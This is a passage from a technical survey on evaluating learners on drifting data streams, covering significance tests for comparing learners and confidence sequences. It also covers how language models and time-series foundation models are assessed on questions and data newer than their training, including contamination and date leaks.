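Hammoud and colleagues then built a network, OverAdapt, to exploit this pattern. It keeps a pretrained image network fixed and trains only the last layer, always on the newest pictures. They compared it with networks in which they trained every layer, and measured retention by testing each final network on held-out pictures from the whole stream.

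| Training | Landmarks, online accuracy | Landmarks, retention | Locations, online accuracy | Locations, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, newest pictures (OverAdapt) | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Whole network, newest pictures | 78% | 7% | 24% | 1% |
| Whole network, random past pictures | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

OverAdapt is far more accurate than the no-change baseline on the landmarks, so its kappa-temporal is 64%. It must use the pictures to do this, perhaps to tell apart the few landmarks in the latest uploads. Comparing a learner with the no-change baseline is therefore not enough to reveal that it relies on the last few batches and forgets the rest.

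Their remedy is near-future accuracy, which tests the model on the example S steps after the next one. They choose the smallest S at which the blind classifier does no better than random guessing, which is 256 pictures for the landmarks and 16,384 for the locations. On the landmarks, the networks trained on the newest pictures lost about 70 points, while those trained on random past pictures scored about the same as before and came out well ahead. In a larger comparison using this score, methods designed to prevent forgetting did well, and simple methods often beat elaborate ones when computing power was limited.

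Testing S steps ahead is equivalent to delaying every label by S steps, so it lowers accuracy by the same amount when the data drift. The moving-threshold data have no runs of similar labels for the learner to use as a shortcut, yet testing 100 steps ahead lowers its accuracy by 8 points, just as late labels did. Hammoud and colleagues pick the smallest workable S to limit this effect, but a lower score can still reflect drift as well as the loss of shortcuts. Online accuracy is the right score for a system that gets the last uploader's labels before the next picture arrives, and near-future accuracy is right for one that gets them later.

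Near-future accuracy is now one of the field's listed metrics, for example in *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024), but it has not replaced online accuracy. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) still chooses learners' settings by their online accuracy over the whole stream. On a stream like the landmarks, this would favour settings that make learners forget quickly. The paper reports accuracy on earlier tasks separately.

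*Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) shows why separate measures help. As well as measuring online accuracy, it tests the network every 50 batches on all the classes seen so far and reports the average and worst results. The paper's system had an online accuracy of 97.7%, against 97.0% for DER++, an established method, on the same training schedule. But on the tests of all classes seen so far, DER++'s average result was 1.7 points higher and its worst result was 6.5 points higher.

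Other researchers treat dependence as something learners should exploit. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) argues that existing stream benchmarks lack the right kind of temporal dependence and builds its own, partly from weather, air-quality and power records. Some of the labels depend on how a measurement has changed since the previous reading, so a learner has to remember earlier inputs. This is harder than repeating the previous label, and a learner that succeeds has found a real pattern.

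### Counting errors in a comparison

To compare two learners A and B on one stream, an evaluator can run both through the same test-then-train loop. Gama and colleagues propose the Q statistic, the logarithm of the ratio of their total losses:

Q = ln( S_A / S_B )

A negative value means that A has the lower total loss. On the moving threshold, the updating learner has an expected 21.6 errors after 200 steps and the frozen model has 36, so Q is ln(0.6), or −0.51. At step 200, their error rates are 10.8% and 26%, and the logarithm of that ratio is −0.88. Q understates the current gap because it includes the early steps, when the frozen model was better. It changes sign at about step 20, ten steps after the learner overtakes the frozen model. As with a single score, a window or fading factor shortens this lag. Q shows which learner has the lower total loss and by what ratio, but it does not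 include a margin of error.

McNemar's test is meant to separate real differences from luck. It ignores the examples on which both learners are right or both are wrong. If A alone is wrong on a examples and B alone is wrong on b, the statistic is

M = (a − b)² / (a + b)

For two equally accurate learners, M exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and 6.635 about 1% of the time. In the comparison at step 0 of the moving threshold, the two models disagreed on about 100 of 10,000 examples and the frozen model got 90 of them right, so M is (90 − 10)²/100, or 64.

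The test needs only two counters, which suits a stream, but M grows in proportion to the number of examples whenever the two learners' accuracies differ. Suppose learners A and B disagree on one example in ten, and A is right on 51% of those. Their accuracies differ by only 0.2 points, but M will typically pass 3.84 after about 96,000 examples, and many streams are much longer than that.

Gama and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes on an artificial stream with drift, where only one version relearned after a change. Once M passed 6.635, it stayed above that value, so it did not reflect later changes in the gap between the two versions. Computing M over a window or with a fading factor solved this, but different fading factors led to different conclusions about when the difference was significant.

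### Parallel copies of a learner

Bifet and colleagues tested how often these methods find differences that do not exist. They trained pairs of random forests with the same algorithm but different random seeds on 13 real and artificial streams, using ten folds, 50 runs and a 5% significance level. A sound test should report a difference in about 5% of runs. In a second experiment, they changed some of one classifier's predictions at random, so a good test should find a difference. Under their formula, changing 5% of the predictions of an 80% accurate two-class classifier lowers its accuracy by 3.5 points.

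| Test | Found a difference between identical algorithms | Found the difference after they changed 5% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | 42–80% of runs | 56–94% |
| Sign test | 9–12% | 44–83% |
| Wilcoxon's signed-rank test | 10–19% | 51–84% |

The ranges cover different ways of making the folds. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't suit a stream, so Bifet and colleagues run k copies of each learner side by side and divide the incoming examples among them:

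- In cross-validation, each example tests one randomly chosen copy and trains all the others.
- In split-validation, each example trains one copy and tests the others.
- In bootstrap validation, each copy gets a random weight for each example, from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The weight is zero about 37% of the time, and the example then tests that copy. Otherwise the copy trains on the example, counting it as many times as the weight.

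In the test-then-train versions, copies also predict the examples they are about to train on. Each copy produces its own score, so ten copies of A and ten of B give ten pairs of scores.

Wilcoxon's test ranks the ten differences by size, ignoring their sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. In an example from the paper, A wins eight folds by between 0.03 and 2.39 points, and B wins two by 0.01 and 0.02. B's wins are the two smallest differences, so their ranks add up to 1 + 2 = 3. This is below the limit of 8 for ten folds at the 5% level, so the difference is statistically significant.

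McNemar's test compares two classifiers example by example, while Wilcoxon's compares them fold by fold, so a longer stream gives only McNemar's test more data points. With ten folds, the two-sided p-value from Wilcoxon's test can't fall below 2/1,024, however long the stream. With five folds, it can't fall below 2/32, so the test can never reach the 5% level. Bifet and colleagues think McNemar's test fails because it becomes sensitive enough to detect tiny differences caused by random fluctuation.

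Those detections by McNemar's test can be correct, because two forests with different seeds are different models and one may really be 0.2 points better on a given stream. But they don't show that one algorithm is better than the other, since a new pair of seeds might reverse the result. Folds show some of this variation between training runs.

Cross-validation and bootstrap validation found real differences more often than split-validation, probably because each copy of the model trained on more of the examples (90% with cross-validation and 63% with the bootstrap, against 10% with split-validation). The average test-then-train run took about 1,200 seconds with cross-validation, 810 with the bootstrap and 110 with split-validation. Bifet and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the best use of computing time. Haug and colleagues recommend an ordinary test-then-train run unless the evaluator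 needs a significance test, in which case they recommend cross-validation. They note that hypothesis tests are rather uncommon in research on data streams.

Wilcoxon's test still found false differences two to four times as often as the 5% level allows. The test assumes the folds are independent, but in tenfold cross-validation any two copies of a learner share eight-ninths of their training data. Bifet and colleagues think this dependence is the likely cause and say it needs further study.

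Folds also change which recent labels a learner sees. On the invented stream where labels repeat 85% of the time, a no-change predictor that sees only the labels its copy trains on would be about 84% accurate under cross-validation, 80% under the bootstrap and 59% under split-validation. Comparing fast-forgetting learners in folds can therefore give different results than comparing them in real use, especially with split-validation.

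### One recorded order

All ten copies process the same events in the same order, so folds cannot show how a comparison would have changed if a change in the data had arrived earlier or more suddenly. Evaluators can generate other orderings with controlled permutations, which rearrange the recorded examples but preserve some chosen property of the stream.

Another kind of shuffle moves whole blocks of the stream, which keeps most neighbouring steps together but changes the sequence of conditions. Suppose an evaluator cuts the first 200 steps of the moving-threshold stream into four blocks of 50 and replays them in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The frozen model, fitted at step 0, still averages 82%, because its errors do not depend on the order. The threshold now jumps suddenly three times, and the average accuracy of the learner that uses the threshold from ten steps ago falls from 89.2% to 87.8%.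 That learner is still clearly better than the frozen model, so its advantage does not depend on the threshold rising gradually.

If the ranking changes from one permutation to the next, the original result depends on the order in which events happened to arrive. But permutations only rearrange the recorded data, so they can't produce a kind of change that never occurred. Moving blocks also creates jumps that may be unrealistic. Permuted runs share the same examples, so a thousand of them are not a thousand independent tests.

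Testing on several unrelated streams gives broader evidence. The 2026 comparison on 24 streams ranks the methods on each stream by average kappa and corrects its significance tests for the number of pairs it compares. The result describes how the methods perform across those streams, and it applies to a new stream only if that stream resembles them.

### Comparisons that allow continuous monitoring

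People comparing two learners on a live stream usually check the results as they come in, and may stop when one is clearly ahead. An ordinary 5% significance test allows for only one look, at a sample size chosen in advance. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies systems that use language models as judges, repeated such a test after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the drift-free streams in one data set and 67% in another.

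Choe and Ramdas compare two forecasters in a way that stays valid under continuous monitoring. At each step, take the difference between the two scores, and let S_t be the sum of these differences minus their expected values given the past. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma, the expected value of

exp( λS_t − λ²t/2 )

never rises from one step to the next, whatever the outcomes do. The quantity starts at 1, like a gambler's money in a game that is never in the gambler's favour. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that such a gambler ever becomes rich. The chance of ever having 20 times the starting amount is at most 1/20, however long the game goes on. The quantity becomes large only if S_t moves far from zero, so this limits S_t at all steps at once.

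Averaging over many values of λ gives a confidence sequence, whose intervals all contain the true values with probability at least 1 − α. In its simplest form the margin after t examples is

√( (t + ρ) · ln( (t + ρ) / (α²ρ) ) ) / t

The evaluator picks the constant ρ in advance to make the intervals narrowest at a chosen stream length. The table uses ρ = 1,000 and α = 0.05, and compares the margin with that of an ordinary Hoeffding interval for a sample size fixed beforehand.

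| Examples | Margin for one planned look | Margin valid at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.6 points | 11.6 points |
| 10,000 | 2.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.86 points | 1.04 points |

Choe and Ramdas usually use a tighter version that estimates how much the differences vary. If two learners disagree on only one example in ten, the differences vary much less than in the worst case, which makes the margin on a long stream roughly a third as wide.

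They applied it to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019 and found that betting odds had beaten FiveThirtyEight's forecasts on average. The interval for the average difference entirely favoured the betting odds from about the 10,000th game onwards. They could check the interval throughout without invalidating the result.

The same mathematics gives an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the e-process has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. An evaluator can therefore reject the hypothesis as soon as the e-process reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. Henzi and Ziegel's earlier test uses the hypothesis that A is never better than B. If A is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on all other days, that test will eventually reject, even though A is worse on average. Choe and Ramdas instead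 test the hypothesis that A is no better than B on average.

These guarantees require few assumptions. Both forecasters must issue their forecasts before the outcome, and the scores must lie within known limits. Zero-one loss and the Brier score are bounded, but the logarithmic score is not, so it needs a modified method. The outcomes can be dependent, and their distribution can drift. The older Diebold–Mariano test, common in economics, assumes that the data are stationary. The Giacomini–White test allows change but restricts the forecasters to a fixed window of past data. Both tests also need a sample size fixed in advance.

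The average covers the whole past, so an evaluator interested in the current difference has to restart the sequence or limit it to recent periods. The comparison is also between two particular series of forecasts. Like McNemar's test, it can therefore correctly show that one run of an algorithm did better on this stream than another run that differed only in its random seed.

Later work uses the same tools to monitor a single model. *What Changed?* (2026) found that a drift test repeated on every block of data raised nearly random alarms in borderline cases. An e-process raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect real changes. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a model's predictions and the true labels have the same distribution for the same inputs. This test can also be run after every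 label without raising the overall chance of a false alarm.

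## Language models and questions newer than the training data

A large language model is usually a frozen model. Its developer trains it on text collected up to some date, the training cutoff, and people then use it for months or years while the world changes. The relevant quantity is again R_t(f) for a fixed f, with t now measured from the cutoff.

A fixed set of test questions becomes a less reliable measure of a language model over time for two reasons. First, the world changes, so people ask new questions and some old questions get new answers, which means the test set no longer comes from P_t. Second, test questions spread across the web and enter the training data of later models, which breaks the condition that the model must not depend on the test examples. A model that has memorised the answers scores too high, while a model with current knowledge can score too low because the reference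 answers in older benchmarks go out of date, as *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) shows.

### Accuracy by the date of the question

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) traces this research back to 2021, when Lazaridou and colleagues found that a language model predicted text less well the longer after its training period the text was written. More recent studies measure accuracy on dated questions. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, had a language model write questions from daily news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. Answering a question means predicting something its article reported, so the answer has the same date as the article. The set contains 16,783 true-or-false questions and 14,727 four-option multiple-choice questions.

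Eight models answered without access to search. Over the period, their average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on the true-or-false questions, where guessing would score about 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on the multiple-choice questions. Part of the fall came from models refusing to answer, which Dai and colleagues counted as errors.

The decline in accuracy often began before the cutoff. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of 4.2% per year before its April 2023 cutoff and by 18.5% per year afterwards. By contrast, in *TiEBe* (2025), which asks about notable world events, accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy fell roughly linearly as the medical guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

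A model may also not have a single, clear cutoff date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs within one model, because each phase of training adds its own knowledge. Declared cutoffs can also differ from measured ones by months or even years. An evaluator who wants questions from after the cutoff should therefore leave a margin after the declared date.

### Are the newer questions harder?

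As with the later periods in Wild-Time, the newer questions may simply be harder for any model. One check is to give the same questions to models with different cutoffs. The results of Dai and colleagues allow this for the multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Training cutoff | Accuracy, 2022 questions | 2023 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
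| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |

From 2022 to 2023, GPT-4 lost 10.4 points and Claude lost 5.0 on the same questions, although Claude's training data covered both years. If Claude's loss measures how much harder the questions became, about 5 points of GPT-4's loss come from the questions being newer than its training data. The 2024 questions were also newer than Claude's training data, and Claude lost 7.5 points. GPT-3.5, whose training data predated all three years, gained 1.6 points in 2024, so that year's questions were not harder for every model.

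This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that harder questions would lower both models' scores by the same number of points. That assumption is fragile. Llama 3 8B has almost the same cutoff as GPT-4, but its score fell only 2.7 points in 2023, less than Claude's. A weak model does poorly on questions about recent events even before its cutoff, so its score has less room to fall. The models compared should therefore be similar in strength.

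Dai and colleagues also gave the models the article containing the answer. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still declined as the questions got newer. They attribute the decline to outdated internal representations. The questions may also have contributed, because in October 2024 the researchers switched to newer models to write them.

The change in accuracy after a model's cutoff also depends on the form of the question. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, used a language model to turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models were on average 2.2 points more accurate on problems from papers published after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. The researchers then blanked out terms in the abstracts of 400 of these papers and asked three models to fill the gaps. These models were 0.7 to 2.3 points less accurate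 on papers published after their cutoffs. Having seen the text helps a model fill a gap, while solving a problem depends more on mathematical skills that do not go out of date.

### Scoring only on later material

An evaluator can avoid old questions by replacing them regularly. LiveBench, a benchmark built from recent competitions, papers and news, replaces about one-sixth of its questions every month, according to *Position* (2026), so the whole set changes in about six months. This is a periodic holdout with a renewed test set. If each month's questions draw on that month's material, and a model's training data end three months before the test, about half the questions will still predate the cutoff.

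*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well a language model predicts newly published fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. The score is the size the text would have if compressed using the model's probabilities, as a percentage of its original size, so lower is better. On 7,000 samples from July 2026, Gemma-4-31B (31 billion parameters) scored 6.0%, and a model with half a billion parameters scored 9.9%. Every model received the same text, so the ranking is fair for that month, but differences between months would also reflect how predictable each month's text was. Tan and colleagues note that a new page can repeat old text, so recent publication alone does not make a test set clean.

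Forecasting questions are a stricter test, because nobody knows the answer when the model responds. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions from prediction platforms and questions generated from regularly updated data, such as economic series. A new system appears on its main leaderboard 50 days after submission, which is an example of label delay.

Asking a language model to predict outcomes that are not yet known resembles test-then-train evaluation, because every prediction precedes its outcome, which satisfies Dawid's "No peeping" rule. But the model is not then trained on those outcomes, so the score describes a frozen model and depends on the model's age. A new release from the same developer is like a refit in rolling-origin evaluation, except that the developer chooses the date and may change the model's design as well as its data. Questions that resolve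 on the same date can depend on the same events, so they may not be independent.

Changing questions also complicate comparisons between forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, and the latest models had answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts scores for question difficulty, as it explains in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In *Not So Fast*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objects that improving systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. The institute agrees that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round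 of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus does not need this adjustment because it scores bots and professional forecasters against each other. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This supports the finding that the best AI systems have roughly caught up with expert forecasters.

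### Search tools and questions about the past

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so many researchers use retrospective tests, in which a system forecasts a recent event as if it had not yet happened, using only information published before a chosen forecast date. If the model's training data extend past that date, they may include the outcome, and no instruction can reliably stop the model from using it.

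Search tools are a second way to give a model information from after its training. They partly replace the missing training step, because a frozen model that can read this week's news behaves more like one that keeps learning. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, measured this benefit with 287 yes-or-no questions posed as of 1 July 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested. Their score is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always giving a probability of 50%. Without search, eight models scored between 50.3 and 55.0. Search raised every model's score, by 3.4 points on average. On 54 questions that also had a price on the prediction market Polymarket, every model did worse than the market without search, but the leading models matched it with search.

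To test whether leaked outcomes caused the improvement, Wang and colleagues also ran the models with only an archive of pages captured before 1 July. These pages cannot contain later facts, and the models still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement with them. For live web search, a separate language model checked the date of each page's content without seeing the question, and withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Some leaks may remain in the questions themselves, because the question writers could see some outcomes. All the questions share one forecast date, so they give only one sample of how the world changes.

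*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions each and found that information from after the cutoff date often got through and substantially inflated forecasting scores. To prevent such leaks, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines date filters with a model that looks for leaks, limits on the dates other tools can return, and a block on sites that publish the outcomes.

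The choice of questions can also leak information about later events. Someone who writes questions today about last year will tend to ask about things that later made the news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that if a company closed down, fewer articles mention it afterwards, so questions about its later results are less likely to appear. The paper proposes using only questions for which every possible outcome could have been verified.

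Researchers often test for leakage, where a model has memorised the answers, by comparing its scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They gave five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model's knowledge becomes stale. They also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate this effect from leakage. For example, if a model's error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it, the gap could come entirely from stale knowledge, or entirely from leakage that lowered the earlier error from 0.20.

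Their two remedies compare the model's scores with an outside reference. If the training cutoff is known, the evaluator can look for a sudden change in score there, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. The alternative is a difference-in-differences comparison with a similar model that cannot have seen the outcomes. To test the methods, they trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. At the simulated cutoff, that copy's score dropped by 0.053 and the other's by 0.001. Among released models, they found a significant change for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. Five other models scored better on older questions but showed no significant leakage, although the tests could have missed small effects.

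### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a large network that developers train once on many numerical series, such as electricity use or rainfall, and then use to continue new series from their recent history without further training. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that held-out tests no longer guarantee that these models have not seen the test data. The training data come from the same public archives as the benchmarks, and outsiders often cannot check what they include, so a model may achieve a low error by recalling series it saw in training. Private test sets and time cutoffs help only until the test data become public and are used to train the next model.

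Recall can also be indirect. *TS-Arena* (2025) gives the example of bus and metro passenger counts in the same city. A model trained on the bus counts for a given month has learned something about metro traffic in that month, even if its training data did not include the metro counts.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured how much models gain from being tested on data they were trained on. The training files of the Chronos models contain daily records from some US rain gauges but not from others nearby. Over the same years, the models did slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, Yang and colleagues concluded that any hidden advantage was below about 6% of the loss. The result covers one family of models and one kind of data, and the check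 was possible only because the training files were public.

New data are not automatically a fair reference. Records from June 2024 onwards, after the models' release, were easier to forecast than older records from the same gauges, with a loss about 8% lower for one model. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have combined the effect of any leakage with the effect of a change in the weather.

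Zhao and colleagues propose testing models on explicitly defined failures. The evaluator applies a change with stated parameters to a real series, such as a sensor drifting by a given amount or a sudden surge in demand, and reports the error for each type and severity of change. They distinguish temporary events from lasting changes, and changes in one variable from changes in several. Part of their motivation is the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when demand forecasting models with low held-out error failed as heating demand rose sharply and power plants froze.

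They suggest that evaluators keep some combinations of parameters secret, in case developers train for the published scenarios. The tests protect less fully against recall, because when a change affects only the input, the correct forecast is still the original future of the series, which the model may have memorised. The tests also cannot predict average error, because that depends on how often each condition will occur as the data drifts. A model with an error of 5% in normal weeks and 30% in cold snaps averages 6.25% if cold snaps fill a twentieth of the weeks, and 10% if they fill a fifth.

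Live tests address recall directly. On TS-Arena, developers must submit forecasts of energy series before the next measurement exists. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) cites Dawid's prequential approach for a similar test on activity at 400 popular software projects. At each date, the models receive the recent history and forecast the next period before its data arrive. Their weights stay fixed, but the input history is always up to date, so the system as a whole can adapt.

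Garza and colleagues divide each error by the error from always predicting zero. In results up to 12 February 2026, the median ratio was between 0.61 and 0.79 for the four foundation models and above 1 for every statistical method. On a score for the whole predicted distribution, even the best model did slightly worse than predicting zero, with a median ratio of 1.06.
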